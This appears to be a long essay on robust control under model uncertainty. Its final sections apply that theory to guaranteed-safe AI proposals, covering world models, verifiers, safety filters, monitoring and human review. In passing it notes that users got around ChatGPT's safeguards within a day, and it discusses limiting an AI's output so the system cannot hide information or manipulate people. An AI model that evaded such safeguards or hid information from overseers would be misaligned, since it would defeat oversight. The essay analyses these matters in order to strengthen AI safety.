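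The most common extra assumption is that the tests are a random sample. If each test has probability p of exceeding the error bound, the probability that 1,000 independent tests all stay within it is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5 percent for p = 0.003. An engineer who runs 1,000 such tests and never sees the bound exceeded can be 95 percent confident that p is below 0.3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that p is below one in a million would take about three million tests.

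This result holds only for the conditions the engineer sampled. A thousand tests in summer don't bound the errors in winter, and if they were all run on one machine, they count as a single sample of the production line. The calculation also doesn't limit the size of the rare errors. Installing the new controller changes the conditions too, because a faster controller excites frequencies that the earlier tests may barely have reached.

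### Controllers designed directly from data

An engineer can sometimes stabilize a plant without identifying it. If x⁺ = ax + u and the data limit a to between 1.1 and 1.5, the controller u = −kx stabilizes the system for every possible a as long as k lies between 0.5 and 2.1. The data are *informative* for stabilization, although they don't determine a. If the interval for a were 2 or more wide, no single k would stabilize the system for every a in it.

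Van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, extended this idea to plants with many states and inputs. The data and a noise bound give a quadratic inequality that the unknown plant must satisfy. Requiring the controller to stabilize the plant gives a second one. The controller works if every plant that satisfies the data inequality also satisfies the stability inequality. Their *matrix S-lemma* shows that, under a mild condition, this is true exactly when subtracting some nonnegative multiple of the data inequality from the stability inequality leaves an expression that is never negative. This condition can be written as a linear matrix inequality, so a solver can search for the multiple and the controller together. The test is exact when the same Lyapunov function must prove stability for every plant in the set.

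One test of the method used a simulated unstable plant with three states and 20 time steps of data. As the limit on the squared size of the noise rose from 0.5 to 2.4, the share of data sets that yielded a controller fell from 100 to 73 percent. Another test, on a fighter aircraft model with 750 samples, compared the resulting controllers with one that was designed from the exact model and has a cost of 1.000. The table gives the assumed limit as a multiple of the noise's expected energy.

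| Standard deviation of the noise | Assumed limit on its energy | Cost on the true aircraft model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.35 | 1.007 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.146 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 3.579 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 2.706 |
| 1 | 1.35 | no controller found |

Tightening the assumed limit from 1.35 to 1.22 cut the cost by a quarter, although the noise level did not change. Van Waarde and colleagues could verify that both limits held because they had generated the noise themselves, but on a real aircraft nobody observes the noise separately.

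The noise bound may also have to cover nonlinear dynamics and errors in measuring the state, which, as the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes, can be part of the disturbance term. For example, a neglected term of 0.1x² contributes at most 0.1 while |x| stays below 1, but 0.9 at x = 3. A bound that was correct during the experiment can therefore fail if the new controller takes the state outside the range the experiment covered.

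### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the noise bound with an assumption about sampling. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) applies it to systems that come in many designs, such as airfoils of different shapes. A neural network predicts the dynamics of each design from its dimensions. The engineer measures the network's errors on 200 designs that weren't in its training data. For 95 percent coverage, the error bound is the 191st smallest of those errors.

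The next design's error falls within this bound with at least 95 percent probability if the new design and the 200 old ones are *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of the 201 is equally likely. This holds even if the network is poor, but the bound is then large. 200 designs are too few for 99.9 percent coverage, so at that level the method returns an infinite bound.

In robust control, the true dynamics of the 200 designs are also unknown, and the engineer has only estimates from recorded motions. Patel and colleagues prove that the coverage holds despite normally distributed estimation errors if, for each design, the true dynamics are concentrated inside the predicted set. In their simulations, the sets had the intended coverage.

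The controllers did less well. For the airfoil and a load-positioning system, the median extra cost over the optimum was only 0.1 percent, but that figure leaves out the unstable cases. Unstable cases made up 7 percent of the tests for load positioning, 27 percent for the airfoil, 41 percent for an electrical microgrid, 56 percent for a nuclear plant and 67 percent for a rotating pendulum. Most alternatives were worse, although one H-infinity design failed in only 6.5 percent of the microgrid tests. A set with the right coverage may still be too large for any single controller to stabilize. The convergence proof also assumes that every controller the algorithm tries stabilizes the whole set, and Patel and colleagues know of no efficient way to enforce this.

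Exchangeability is doubtful in the intended application, because an engineer who uses the method to search for the best design doesn't pick one at random. The search favours designs for which the network predicts good behaviour, and some of these will look good because the prediction is wrong.

### Unfalsified control

In *The unfalsified control concept and learning* (1997), Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao proposed dropping the plant model and its error bound. They introduced *unfalsified control*, which uses data to rule out controllers instead of plants, possibly before anyone has connected those controllers to the plant. On a later web page, *Unfalsified Control Theory*, Safonov advises engineers to avoid criteria that depend on noise models or other prior beliefs.

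The method computes the command that would have led a candidate controller to produce the recorded input. For a controller u = C(r − y), that command is r = u/C + y. If the plant received u = 1 while its output was y = 3, a controller with C = 2 would have needed a command of 3.5, and one with C = 0.5 a command of 5. The engineer can then score each candidate by comparing the recorded behaviour with its hypothetical command. A switching algorithm connects the candidate with the best score so far, and under certain conditions it settles on a stabilizing controller after finitely many switches.

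*Unfalsified Adaptive Control* (Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, 2007) gives an example of what can happen before the algorithm settles. The plant is 1/(s − 1), and the candidate controllers are C = 2, which stabilizes it, and C = 0.5, which doesn't. The algorithm starts with C = 2 and may switch every five seconds.

| Initial state | Time with the destabilizing controller | Largest control signal |
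|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 seconds | 4 |
| 10 | 20 seconds | 7,483 |
| 50 | 25 seconds | 55,000 |
| 120 | 35 seconds | 1,228,000 |

Each time, the algorithm replaced a working controller with one that made the plant unstable. While the good controller was connected, all the recorded signals stayed bounded, so the bad controller's score could also stay low. Faster switching did not reliably help. With the plant initially at rest, allowing a switch every second instead of every five seconds raised the total time with the wrong controller from 5 to 7 seconds. Allowing one every 0.1 seconds cut the total to 2.5 seconds, but the algorithm then switched six times instead of twice.

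Dehghani and colleagues add that other methods might do no better without prior information about the plant. They also question whether unfalsified control works without such information. The method's guarantee requires that at least one candidate controller stabilizes the plant, and an engineer with no knowledge of the plant has no reason to believe that one does. The method therefore replaces the assumption about model error with one about the list of controllers.

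### When a bound turns out to be wrong

Some wrong bounds are discovered only in operation. After the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1990, its solar arrays shook whenever it passed between sunlight and shadow, because the change in temperature bent them. The shaking was too large for the controller to keep the telescope's pointing within specification. Engineers changed the control software, and astronauts replaced the arrays in 1993. Hubble lost accuracy but remained stable, whereas an oscillation that engineers had considered harmless helped destroy an X-15.

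Smith and Doyle suggest running the invalidation test continuously while the controller operates. At each moment, the test calculates the smallest model error and noise that would explain the latest data. A slow rise in these values may indicate wear, and a sudden jump may indicate a failure. *Validation of model sets*, by Dullerud and Smith, adapts the test to data from a plant under feedback, which is the kind of data a monitor uses.

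A monitor can detect only errors that affect the recorded signals. In the earlier example, the designer allows for 20 percent model error and noise of up to 0.05. Suppose the actual error has grown to 30 percent. With an input of size 0.1, the discrepancy is at most 0.08, and the designer's assumptions could explain up to 0.07 of it. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm only if the noise is near its maximum. Because noise can also hide part of the error, an alarm is certain only when the input exceeds 1. A plant that runs quietly for years can drift outside its uncertainty set unnoticed, until a large manoeuvre reveals the error when the controller most needs an accurate model.

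Engineers can inject test signals to make the error visible earlier, but these signals disturb the plant. They can also design the controller for an error of 30 percent and set the alarm at 20 percent, so that the stability proof still holds when the alarm sounds. The controller then performs worse because it must tolerate errors that the plant may never develop.

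## Learning to control an unknown system with finite data

Van Waarde and colleagues could prove that their controllers were stable, but the engineer had to supply a bound on the noise. If the noise is random and independent from one step to the next, the engineer can use statistics to compute a bound on the model error from the data. The engineer can then aim to guarantee that, after N experiments on an unknown plant, the resulting controller is stable and close to optimal with, say, 95 percent probability.

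### From experiments to a robust controller

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved such a guarantee for LQR with the full state measured. The plant is

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w

with unknown matrices A and B and Gaussian noise w. Their method, *coarse-ID control*, has four steps:

1. Start the plant at rest, apply random inputs for a few time steps, record the result, and repeat this N times.
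2. Fit A and B by least squares.
3. Bound the errors in A and B.
4. Design a controller that stabilizes every plant within those bounds.

For a plant with n states and p inputs, the error in B is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

16 (σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) ln(36/δ) / N),

where σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and the test inputs. The bound for A has a similar form and is smaller if the inputs and noise excite every state strongly. With three states, three inputs, equal noise and inputs, and δ = 5 percent, the formula gives 123/√N, so guaranteeing B to within 0.1 takes 1.5 million experiments.

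Dean and colleagues therefore used the *bootstrap* in their tests. They simulated new data from the fitted model, fitted a second model to those data, and measured how far it was from the first. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the error that only 5 percent of the repetitions exceeded as their bound. This bound was about twice the true error, far tighter than the one from the formula, but they recommend the formula where safety is critical.

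The fourth step uses *system-level synthesis*, which searches over closed-loop responses instead of controllers. For example, suppose a plant with one state, x⁺ = ax + u + w, has the controller u = −kx. After a disturbance of size 1, the state takes the values 1, c, c² and so on, where c = a − k. From c² on, these values are nonlinear in k. But if the engineer treats the successive values of x and u as the unknowns, the plant's equation only requires each x to equal a times the previous x plus the previous u. This condition is linear, so the search becomes convex, and the engineer can recover the controller from the responses afterwards.

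If the estimate of a may be wrong by up to ε, the error forms a loop with the response from w to x, whose gain is 1/(1 − |c|). By the small-gain theorem, the true loop is stable if

γ = ε/(1 − |c|) < 1.

The root-mean-square cost on the true plant is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the cost on the estimated one. With an estimate of 0.95, ε = 0.06 and k = 0.15, γ is 0.3, so the bound allows a 43 percent increase, while the actual worst-case increase is 18 percent.

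Dean and colleagues proved that, once the number of experiments N is large enough, the relative gap between their controller's cost and the optimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many experiments. The constant in this bound depends on the plant. Heavily damped plants are easy to control but hard to estimate, and unstable plants are the reverse.

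They tested the method on a simulated, slightly unstable plant with three weakly coupled states. With 60 experiments of six steps each, a controller designed as if the estimates were exact stabilized the true plant in only about 80 of 100 trials. In the other 20, nothing warned the engineer. The robust method reports that it can't find a controller when the error bounds are too large. (The theoretical bound requires at least 119 experiments here, so at 60 the robust design relied on the bootstrap.)

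When the naive controller was stable, it often performed better than the robust one. Much of the robust method's loss came from minimizing the worst-case bound on the cost. The controllers performed almost ten times better when Dean and colleagues required only robust stability and otherwise minimized the cost on the estimated model, but they could not prove a rate for this version.

### When trusting the estimate is better

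Designing a controller as if the estimated model were exact is called *certainty equivalence*. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that once the model error is small enough, the extra cost is proportional to the square of the error. This is because the cost curve is flat at its minimum, so a slightly wrong controller raises the cost only slightly. The model error shrinks as 1/√N with the amount of data N, so the extra cost shrinks as 1/N.

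The table shows this for a plant with one state and a = 1.01, when the controller minimizes the average of 0.001x² + u².

| Estimated a | Gain k | Extra cost on the true plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.036 | 1.7% |
| 1.00 | 0.031 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.023 | 36% |
| 0.97 | 0.013 | 308% |
| 0.95 | 0.009 | unstable |

Halving the error from 0.01 to 0.005 cuts the extra cost by more than a factor of four. In the last row, the estimated plant is stable without control, so the controller hardly uses the heavily penalized input, and the true plant's state grows.

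A designer who has the same estimate of 0.95 but knows it may be wrong by 0.06 has to allow for a = 1.01. The gain with the lowest worst-case cost is 0.042. If the estimate was right, the cost with this gain is 68 percent above the optimum. The robust design is worth that increase when data are scarce. Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence needs a much smaller model error than robust design does to guarantee stability, and that robustness matters when errors are moderate.

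Their square law also covers LQG. This is consistent with Doyle's counterexample, because the law holds only for sufficiently small errors, and for a fragile plant the errors may have to be tiny.

### Regret

In the methods described so far, learning stops before the controller takes over. When a controller keeps learning while it runs, researchers usually measure its *regret*, which is its total cost over T steps minus the optimal controller's total cost over the same steps.

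A good controller can make it impossible to learn which system it is controlling. Under the controller u = −0.5x, the plants x⁺ = x + u + w and x⁺ = 1.1x + 1.2u + w both become x⁺ = 0.5x + w, so no amount of data can distinguish them unless the controller departs from this rule, for example by adding random inputs.

Over T steps, random inputs of variance s² add regret proportional to s²T. They also reduce the squared model error to about 1/(s²T). Under certainty equivalence, the regret per step from model error is proportional to the squared error, so it totals about 1/s². The sum of these two terms is smallest when s² = 1/√T, and the regret is then proportional to √T. If the regret per step is proportional to the model error itself, as in Dean and colleagues' bound, the same calculation gives T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret would be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

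Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than √T, although others had conjectured that it could grow as slowly as a power of log T. Certainty equivalence with random inputs achieves the √T rate, and its regret also scales optimally with the number of states and inputs.

### Plants that are exponentially hard to learn

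These rates omit constants that depend on the plant and can be enormous. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) proves that the number of measurements needed to identify a linear system can grow exponentially with the number of states. One example is a chain in which each state excites the next. If each of ten states passes on a tenth of its signal, an input of size 1 reaches the last state with a size of about 10⁻⁹. Detecting it against noise of size 1 requires either about 10¹⁸ measurements, which would take some 300 million years at 100 per second, or an input a billion times as strong.

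In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022), Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues proved similar results for stabilization and regret. They also showed that the difficulty grows at most exponentially with the plant's *controllability index*, which is large when a few inputs have to steer many states. Dean and colleagues' test plant had an input for every state, so it avoided this problem.

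Even a plant that is easy to identify can be hard to stabilize. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) traces the difficulty to plants that behave almost identically but have no stabilizing controller in common. A simple case is x⁺ = 1.1x + bu + w, where b is either 0.01 or −0.01. The first plant needs a gain k between 10 and 210, and the second needs one between −210 and −10. With test inputs and noise of size 1, finding the sign of b takes roughly 10,000 measurements.

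When the sensors don't report the full state, controllers trained by reinforcement learning often use a history of past measurements instead. Lee and colleagues point out that their lower bound for LQG still applies to controllers that use this history.

### Choosing among candidate models online

Regret adds up costs over a long run, so it can hide a single dangerous excursion. Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, instead count *mistakes*, the time steps at which the plant violates a stated requirement. The designer supplies a compact set of candidate models, for example by giving each unknown parameter a finite range. The set may be far too large for any single controller. At every step, the algorithm

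1. discards the candidates that can't explain the data;
2. selects one of the remaining candidates, avoiding unnecessary changes from its previous choice;
3. applies a controller that is robust to small errors in the selected model.

Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, solved the simplest case exactly. The plant is x⁺ = ax + u + w, where |w| is at most 1 and the parameter a is constant but unknown, say between −5 and 5. The algorithm takes the midpoint of the values of a that are still possible and sets u to minus that midpoint times x.

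Suppose a disturbance moves x from 0 to 1. The midpoint is still 0, so the controller does nothing. If a = 5 and w = 1, x then jumps to 6. A jump that large is possible only if a = 5, so from then on the controller cancels ax exactly and x never exceeds 1 again. Ho proved that no controller can guarantee a peak below 6. For a between −Δ and Δ, the lowest peak a controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ.

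Random test inputs, which were optimal for regret, do harm here. An initial test input of 0.5 could take x to 1.5 and then to 8.5, because it increases x before the controller has learned anything about a. Ho also shows that a regret bound is not a reliable guide to the worst peak.

For the general algorithm, Ho and colleagues proved that the number of mistakes is at most

M(2γD/ρ + 1).

D is the diameter of the candidate set, and ρ is how much error in the selected model the controllers tolerate. M is the most mistakes they would make if the algorithm always knew the model to within ρ. The factor γ, which is at least 1, limits how far the selection can move in total compared with what the data require. With M = 3, D = 10, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the limit is 123 mistakes.

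The algorithm can limit its mistakes without finding the true model. As long as its selections stay within ρ of one candidate that explains all the data, the plant behaves as if that candidate were true, so the controllers make at most M mistakes during that period. The selection can move only a limited distance in total, so the number of such periods is also limited.

The bound doesn't limit how bad each mistake is. Ho and colleagues prove a separate limit on the size of the state, but it grows exponentially with D. For the example with a between −5 and 5, this limit is about 35,000, although the worst possible peak is 6.

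They also simulated a cart that had to swing up a pole of unknown mass, length and friction, without resets and within limits on the cart's position. Across 900 settings, the algorithm finished within 12 seconds in 80 percent of cases and within 50 seconds in all of them. The same controller with known parameters finished within 12 seconds in 99 percent of cases.

The guarantee requires the true model to be in the set and to stay the same. Ho notes that if a can change at every step and Δ is at least 1, no controller can keep x bounded, because what the controller learned at one step may be wrong at the next.

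### Gaussian processes and neural-network ensembles

For some machines, nobody can write equations with only a few unknown parameters. Engineers can then fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data. They can also train an *ensemble* of neural networks and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ.

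Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) took the second approach in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*. They used the average of the networks' predictions as the nominal model and a multiple of the predictions' standard deviation as the error bound at each state. For example, if the average predicted acceleration is 2 m/s², the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s² and the multiple is 3, the true value should lie between 1.7 and 2.3 m/s².

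As in H-infinity design, they then treat control as a game against the worst allowed error, in which the controller tries to keep the plant out of a set of failure states for a fixed time. Solving the game gives a set of safe starting states and a controller for them. Earlier versions based on Gaussian processes let the error depend only on the state, but here it can also grow with the control input.

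Wang and colleagues tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and report that it behaved safely without being excessively restricted. The safety theorem holds only if the real error stays inside the bound at every state, and they describe the ensemble's uncertainty measure as heuristic. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. If the robot has only driven on dry floors, the networks may all predict the same short braking distance on a wet floor.

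### When the plant is outside the model class

According to *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), coarse-ID control requires the true behaviour to lie in the estimated uncertainty set. The statistical bound ensures this with high probability only if the plant is linear, the model has the right number of states and the noise is independent from step to step.

Suppose that half of each command takes effect at once and half takes effect one step late:

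x⁺ = x + 0.5u + 0.5u₋₁ + w,

where u₋₁ is the previous input. The late half makes the previous input part of the state, but the engineer fits x⁺ = ax + bu. With six-step experiments like those of Dean and colleagues, and inputs and noise of equal size, the estimates converge to a = 1.03 and b = 0.5. If control effort costs almost nothing, the optimal gain on this model is k = 2.05. The fitted model is stable for every k between 0.05 and 4.05, so 2.05 seems to leave as much room as possible on both sides. But the true plant is stable only for k below 2.

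If the real system has a delay that the fitted model omits, more experiments shrink the error bound around the wrong model. The bootstrap doesn't fix this, because it simulates the fitted model. The missing delay invalidates the proof, as missing lag did in the Rohrs counterexamples. Model-error modelling would reveal the delay.

Noise that is correlated over time also biases the estimate. If the plant is x⁺ = 0.5x + w, and each w is half of the previous one plus fresh noise, the least-squares estimate of the coefficient converges to 0.8 instead of 0.5, so a longer experiment doesn't remove the bias.

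The experiments must also be safe to run. Dean and colleagues reset the plant after a few steps, which is impossible for an aircraft in flight. Many online methods instead start from a controller that stabilizes the plant, but an engineer who has one already knows a good deal about the plant. Ho and colleagues need neither a reset nor an initial stabilizing controller, but their general bound on the state can be far too large to be useful.

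Recent work has begun to drop the assumption that the true plant is among the candidate models. Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli (2026), in *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set*, do this for a finite list of linear models. They prove guarantees for finite data and bound the failure probability of an existing algorithm that weights the candidates exponentially.

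But the candidate that predicts best doesn't always give a good controller. If the plant is x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.01u + w and the two candidates for the input coefficient are −0.005 and 0.05, the first is closer to the truth and predicts better in tests with random inputs. But it has the wrong sign, so a controller designed to bring that model's state to zero in one step multiplies the true state by 3.3 at every step. The same design based on the worse predictor multiplies it by 0.88, so the loop is stable.

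When the model class contains the plant, Lee and colleagues recommend running experiments that excite the parameters the controller depends on most, and designing the plant so that it is easier to learn.

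## What robust control implies for guaranteed-safe AI

Engineers can choose which experiments to run on a machine, and they can sometimes redesign it. They usually can't do either with the world in which an AI system acts, yet any proof that the system is safe needs a model of that world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name *guaranteed-safe AI* to a family of proposals for such proofs. The paper argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a system's safety. It points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

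### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, these effects should be "conservatively overapproximated", meaning the model should allow for everything that can happen, even if it also allows for some things that can't.

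The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. For a pump, it might put the chance of a leak each time the pump starts between 0.1 and 0.5 percent, and a verifier would then have to assume 0.5 percent. The set expresses *Knightian* uncertainty, the kind nobody can assign a single probability to.

The AI system can remain a black box. It proposes actions, which take effect only if the verifier approves them, much as a safety filter passes or changes the commands of an unverified neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the world for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a simple backup controller ready to take over.

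Each part has a counterpart in robust control.

| Robust control | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|
| Nominal model | A world model that makes one prediction for each action |
| Uncertainty set | The set of distributions that the world model returns |
| Error bound | The assumptions that fix how wide this set is |
| Required property, such as stability | Safety specification |
| Small-gain test, μ bound or Lyapunov function | The verifier's certificate |
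| Controller | The AI system, or the AI system together with its filter |

Robust control and guaranteed-safe AI differ most in their specifications. A control engineer can define stability in one line, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one based on causes and counterfactuals, but they call it only a starting point.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks world models by the safety they would provide. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 4 is a model formally derived from the laws of physics, and level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. One system may mix levels, with strong models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the people around it. This resembles structured uncertainty in robust control, where each uncertain part of a system has its own error bound.

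Dalrymple and colleagues cite a control theory textbook by Tabuada for the point that engineers routinely write safety specifications when they design controllers automatically, and they name aircraft controllers as a case where people have built adequate world models by hand. The largest programme in the area, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), draws more on control theory. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) calls Lyapunov functions the canonical example of a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check, and lists control barrier functions among the certificates the programme's tools should handle. These programmes have mainly taken certificates from control theory, where the harder problem has usually been bounding the model's error.

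### A sound model need not be exact

The most detailed critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of rules, and that even with complete rules, nobody could measure the present state of the world well enough to derive strong guarantees. Any proof would therefore apply to a severely simplified model of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had guarantees that the software would run as designed, but not that the lander would touch down safely.

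*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. If the specification requires the temperature to stay below 60, that prediction is enough to show that the specification is met.

Robust control supports this reply. Its proofs require a set that contains the real plant, but not a true model. The cruise controller in the first section works even though its model omits the engine's delay. Dickson is right that proofs in guaranteed-safe AI apply to simplified representations, but all proofs about aircraft do too.

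The same approach can cover human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing what people might do without assigning probabilities, which they call *nondeterminism*. The verifier then has to check every possibility.

Suppose a delivery robot must never be moving when it touches a person, and can brake at 2 m/s². The world model allows people to walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s and change direction at any moment. From a speed of v m/s, the robot takes v/2 seconds and v²/4 metres to stop, and a person can approach by v metres in that time. If the robot reacts instantly, it is therefore safe as long as everyone is at least v + v²/4 metres away. At 1 m/s, that distance is 1.25 metres. The proof doesn't require a model of how people decide where to walk.

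This example also has the usual drawbacks. In a crowd where people stand half a metre away, the robot can go no faster than 0.45 m/s, and with people 10 centimetres away it can barely move, although hardly anyone would step in front of it. If somebody runs at 5 m/s, the robot needs a distance of 2.75 metres, so the proof for 1.25 metres doesn't cover that case.

Anyone who doubts the figure of 2 m/s can at least see it and challenge it. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as a major benefit, because regulators and the public could contest assumptions that would otherwise be hidden in training data. The X-29 is a good precedent because its margin requirement was written down, so the authorities knew what they were giving up when they relaxed it.

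A robust control guarantee lapses if the plant leaves its uncertainty set, and monitoring can reveal that it has. Control engineers would therefore disagree with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who objects in a comment on Ammann's reply that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee.

### Who bounds the error?

Ammann's argument depends on the model soundly overapproximating the world. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that "non-vacuous" sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". A model that allows every outcome is sound but vacuous, because the verifier would reject every action. A useful model must include the world's actual behavior while ruling out enough other behavior for the verifier to approve some useful actions.

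Physics and component tests help to find such a set for a machine, but neither helps much for a society. No conservation law limits how many people will act on a rumour. A manufacturer can test 50 actuators, but there is only one world economy, so a century of data from it resembles a long test of a single machine. People also respond to the system being assessed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers who get used to self-driving cars may become more aggressive around them, which would invalidate an earlier safety assessment. Such a reaction is a model error rather than a disturbance, so it can make the loop unstable.

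Biology lies somewhere in between. Ammann proposes a conservative test for whether a virus could infect people. A program would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a loss Ammann accepts.

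In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds says that such modelling would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He notes that about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown and that the calculations would need quantum chemistry. His timescale is a figure of speech, and AI may speed up the work a great deal. The more lasting difficulty is that the test assumes a complete list of the ways into a cell. Overestimating the strength of each listed interaction is safe, but it doesn't account for a route missing from the list. The X-15's designers had a similar problem with the experiment that disturbed its electrical system.

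Steve Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, proposes a way to avoid modelling the biology. He would have a safety board approve a list of DNA sequences and build synthesis machines that provably make nothing else. The proof then concerns only the machine, and the board's judgement replaces the world model. In reply to Dickson's essay, he argues more generally that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Control engineers similarly redesign a plant, by moving a sensor or adding an actuator, when no controller could make the existing one robust. The drawback of Omohundro's proposal is that the synthesis machines can't make a new sequence until the board has assessed it, and the board may be wrong.

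For human psychology, the sets proposed so far are either unknown or very wide. One commenter asked Ammann for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that nobody can be manipulated by fewer than N bits of information, and limiting the AI system's output accordingly. This builds on Ammann's idea of accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it can hide at most one bit of information in its choice. But nobody knows a safe value of N, and few useful tasks have a single correct answer.

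Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles are fundamental as well as practical, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. That alone would not be decisive, since calculating μ is also NP-hard and engineers manage with upper and lower bounds. The more serious failures in control came from bounds that were wrong, which faster computers can't fix.

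### Does every strategy need such a model?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the objection applies to any strategy for making AI safe, since every strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be false. A world model only makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nothing can ensure it.

This is correct but incomplete. A company that relies on tests also makes a large assumption, that deployment will resemble the tests. But strategies can behave differently when their assumptions fail. Of the two redesigned controllers in the section on nonlinear systems, the one built around a disturbance bound lost control when the disturbance far exceeded that bound, while the other only became less accurate. Someone choosing between safety strategies should therefore ask what happens when the assumptions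 fail, as well as whether they are written down.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, as in the most worrying scenarios, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Feedback weakens this argument. The cruise controller reliably holds the car's speed on hills that its model leaves out, because it measures the speed and corrects it. An AI system could likewise succeed by noticing what went wrong and trying again, even if no one could predict the course of events in advance. It would also need only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen.

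### How errors accumulate

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues show how a proof could take doubts about the model into account. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps on the model should then meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is 37 percent. At one step per second, 10,000 steps last less than three hours. For 99 percent, ε has to be about one in a million. By the sampling rule in the section on error bounds, supporting that value of ε would take about three million random tests with no errors.

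The formula also assumes that the chance of an error at each step stays below ε however long the model has been right. If ε is only the average error rate, the chance of completing all 10,000 steps without an error depends on how the errors cluster. That chance is 99.99 percent for a model that has a 0.01 percent chance of being wrong throughout and is otherwise right throughout. It is zero for a model that is certain to fail exactly once, at a random step, even though its average error rate is the same.

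"Wrong" has to mean that what happens falls outside the set of possibilities the model allows. A model that makes exact predictions is wrong at almost every step, so the formula would be useless for it. Widening the set lowers ε but makes the specification harder to prove.

Searching for good plans makes the problem worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of learned world models, notes that planners can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the model wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as both safe and excellent. A search through 10,000 independent plans then has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one such plan, and if it does, it will probably choose one. An error rate measured on ordinary plans therefore underestimates the error rate among the plans a powerful optimizer selects. A worst-case guarantee doesn't have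 this weakness, as long as the set of models contains the true one.

The size of the errors matters as well as their frequency. Let e be the difference between what the model predicts and what happens. Suppose that it grows by 10 percent at each step and that unmodeled effects add another 0.01:

e⁺ = 1.1e + 0.01.

Starting from zero, e reaches about 11.6 after 50 steps. A sound model must therefore allow for outcomes anywhere within 11.6 of its prediction, and no verifier could prove that the result will be within 1 of the prediction. The error can already exceed 1 at step 26. Reducing the unmodeled effects to a tenth delays this only until step 49.

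If feedback instead halves the error at each step before the next 0.01 arrives, then

e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.01,

and e stays below 0.02 forever. This is the tube calculation from the section on predictive control. The model is no better than before, and the whole improvement, a factor of almost 600 after 50 steps, comes from measuring and correcting.

Corrections have to be frequent. Suppose the error grows as in the first equation and someone periodically halves it. Halving it every seven steps keeps it below 3.7, but waiting eight steps lets it grow without limit because it more than doubles between corrections. If an AI system acts within seconds and people review its work once a week, the reviews may be far too infrequent to keep its errors bounded, depending on how fast its mistakes compound.

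Some harms cannot be corrected. If e = 1 stands for a released pathogen or a war, halving the error afterwards is useless. Much of the success of robust control comes from feedback loops that correct small errors many times before they become large, so its record provides little evidence about one-off decisions. Even with such loops, control engineers have had to plan for unrecoverable states, such as a car being too close to a wall to stop.

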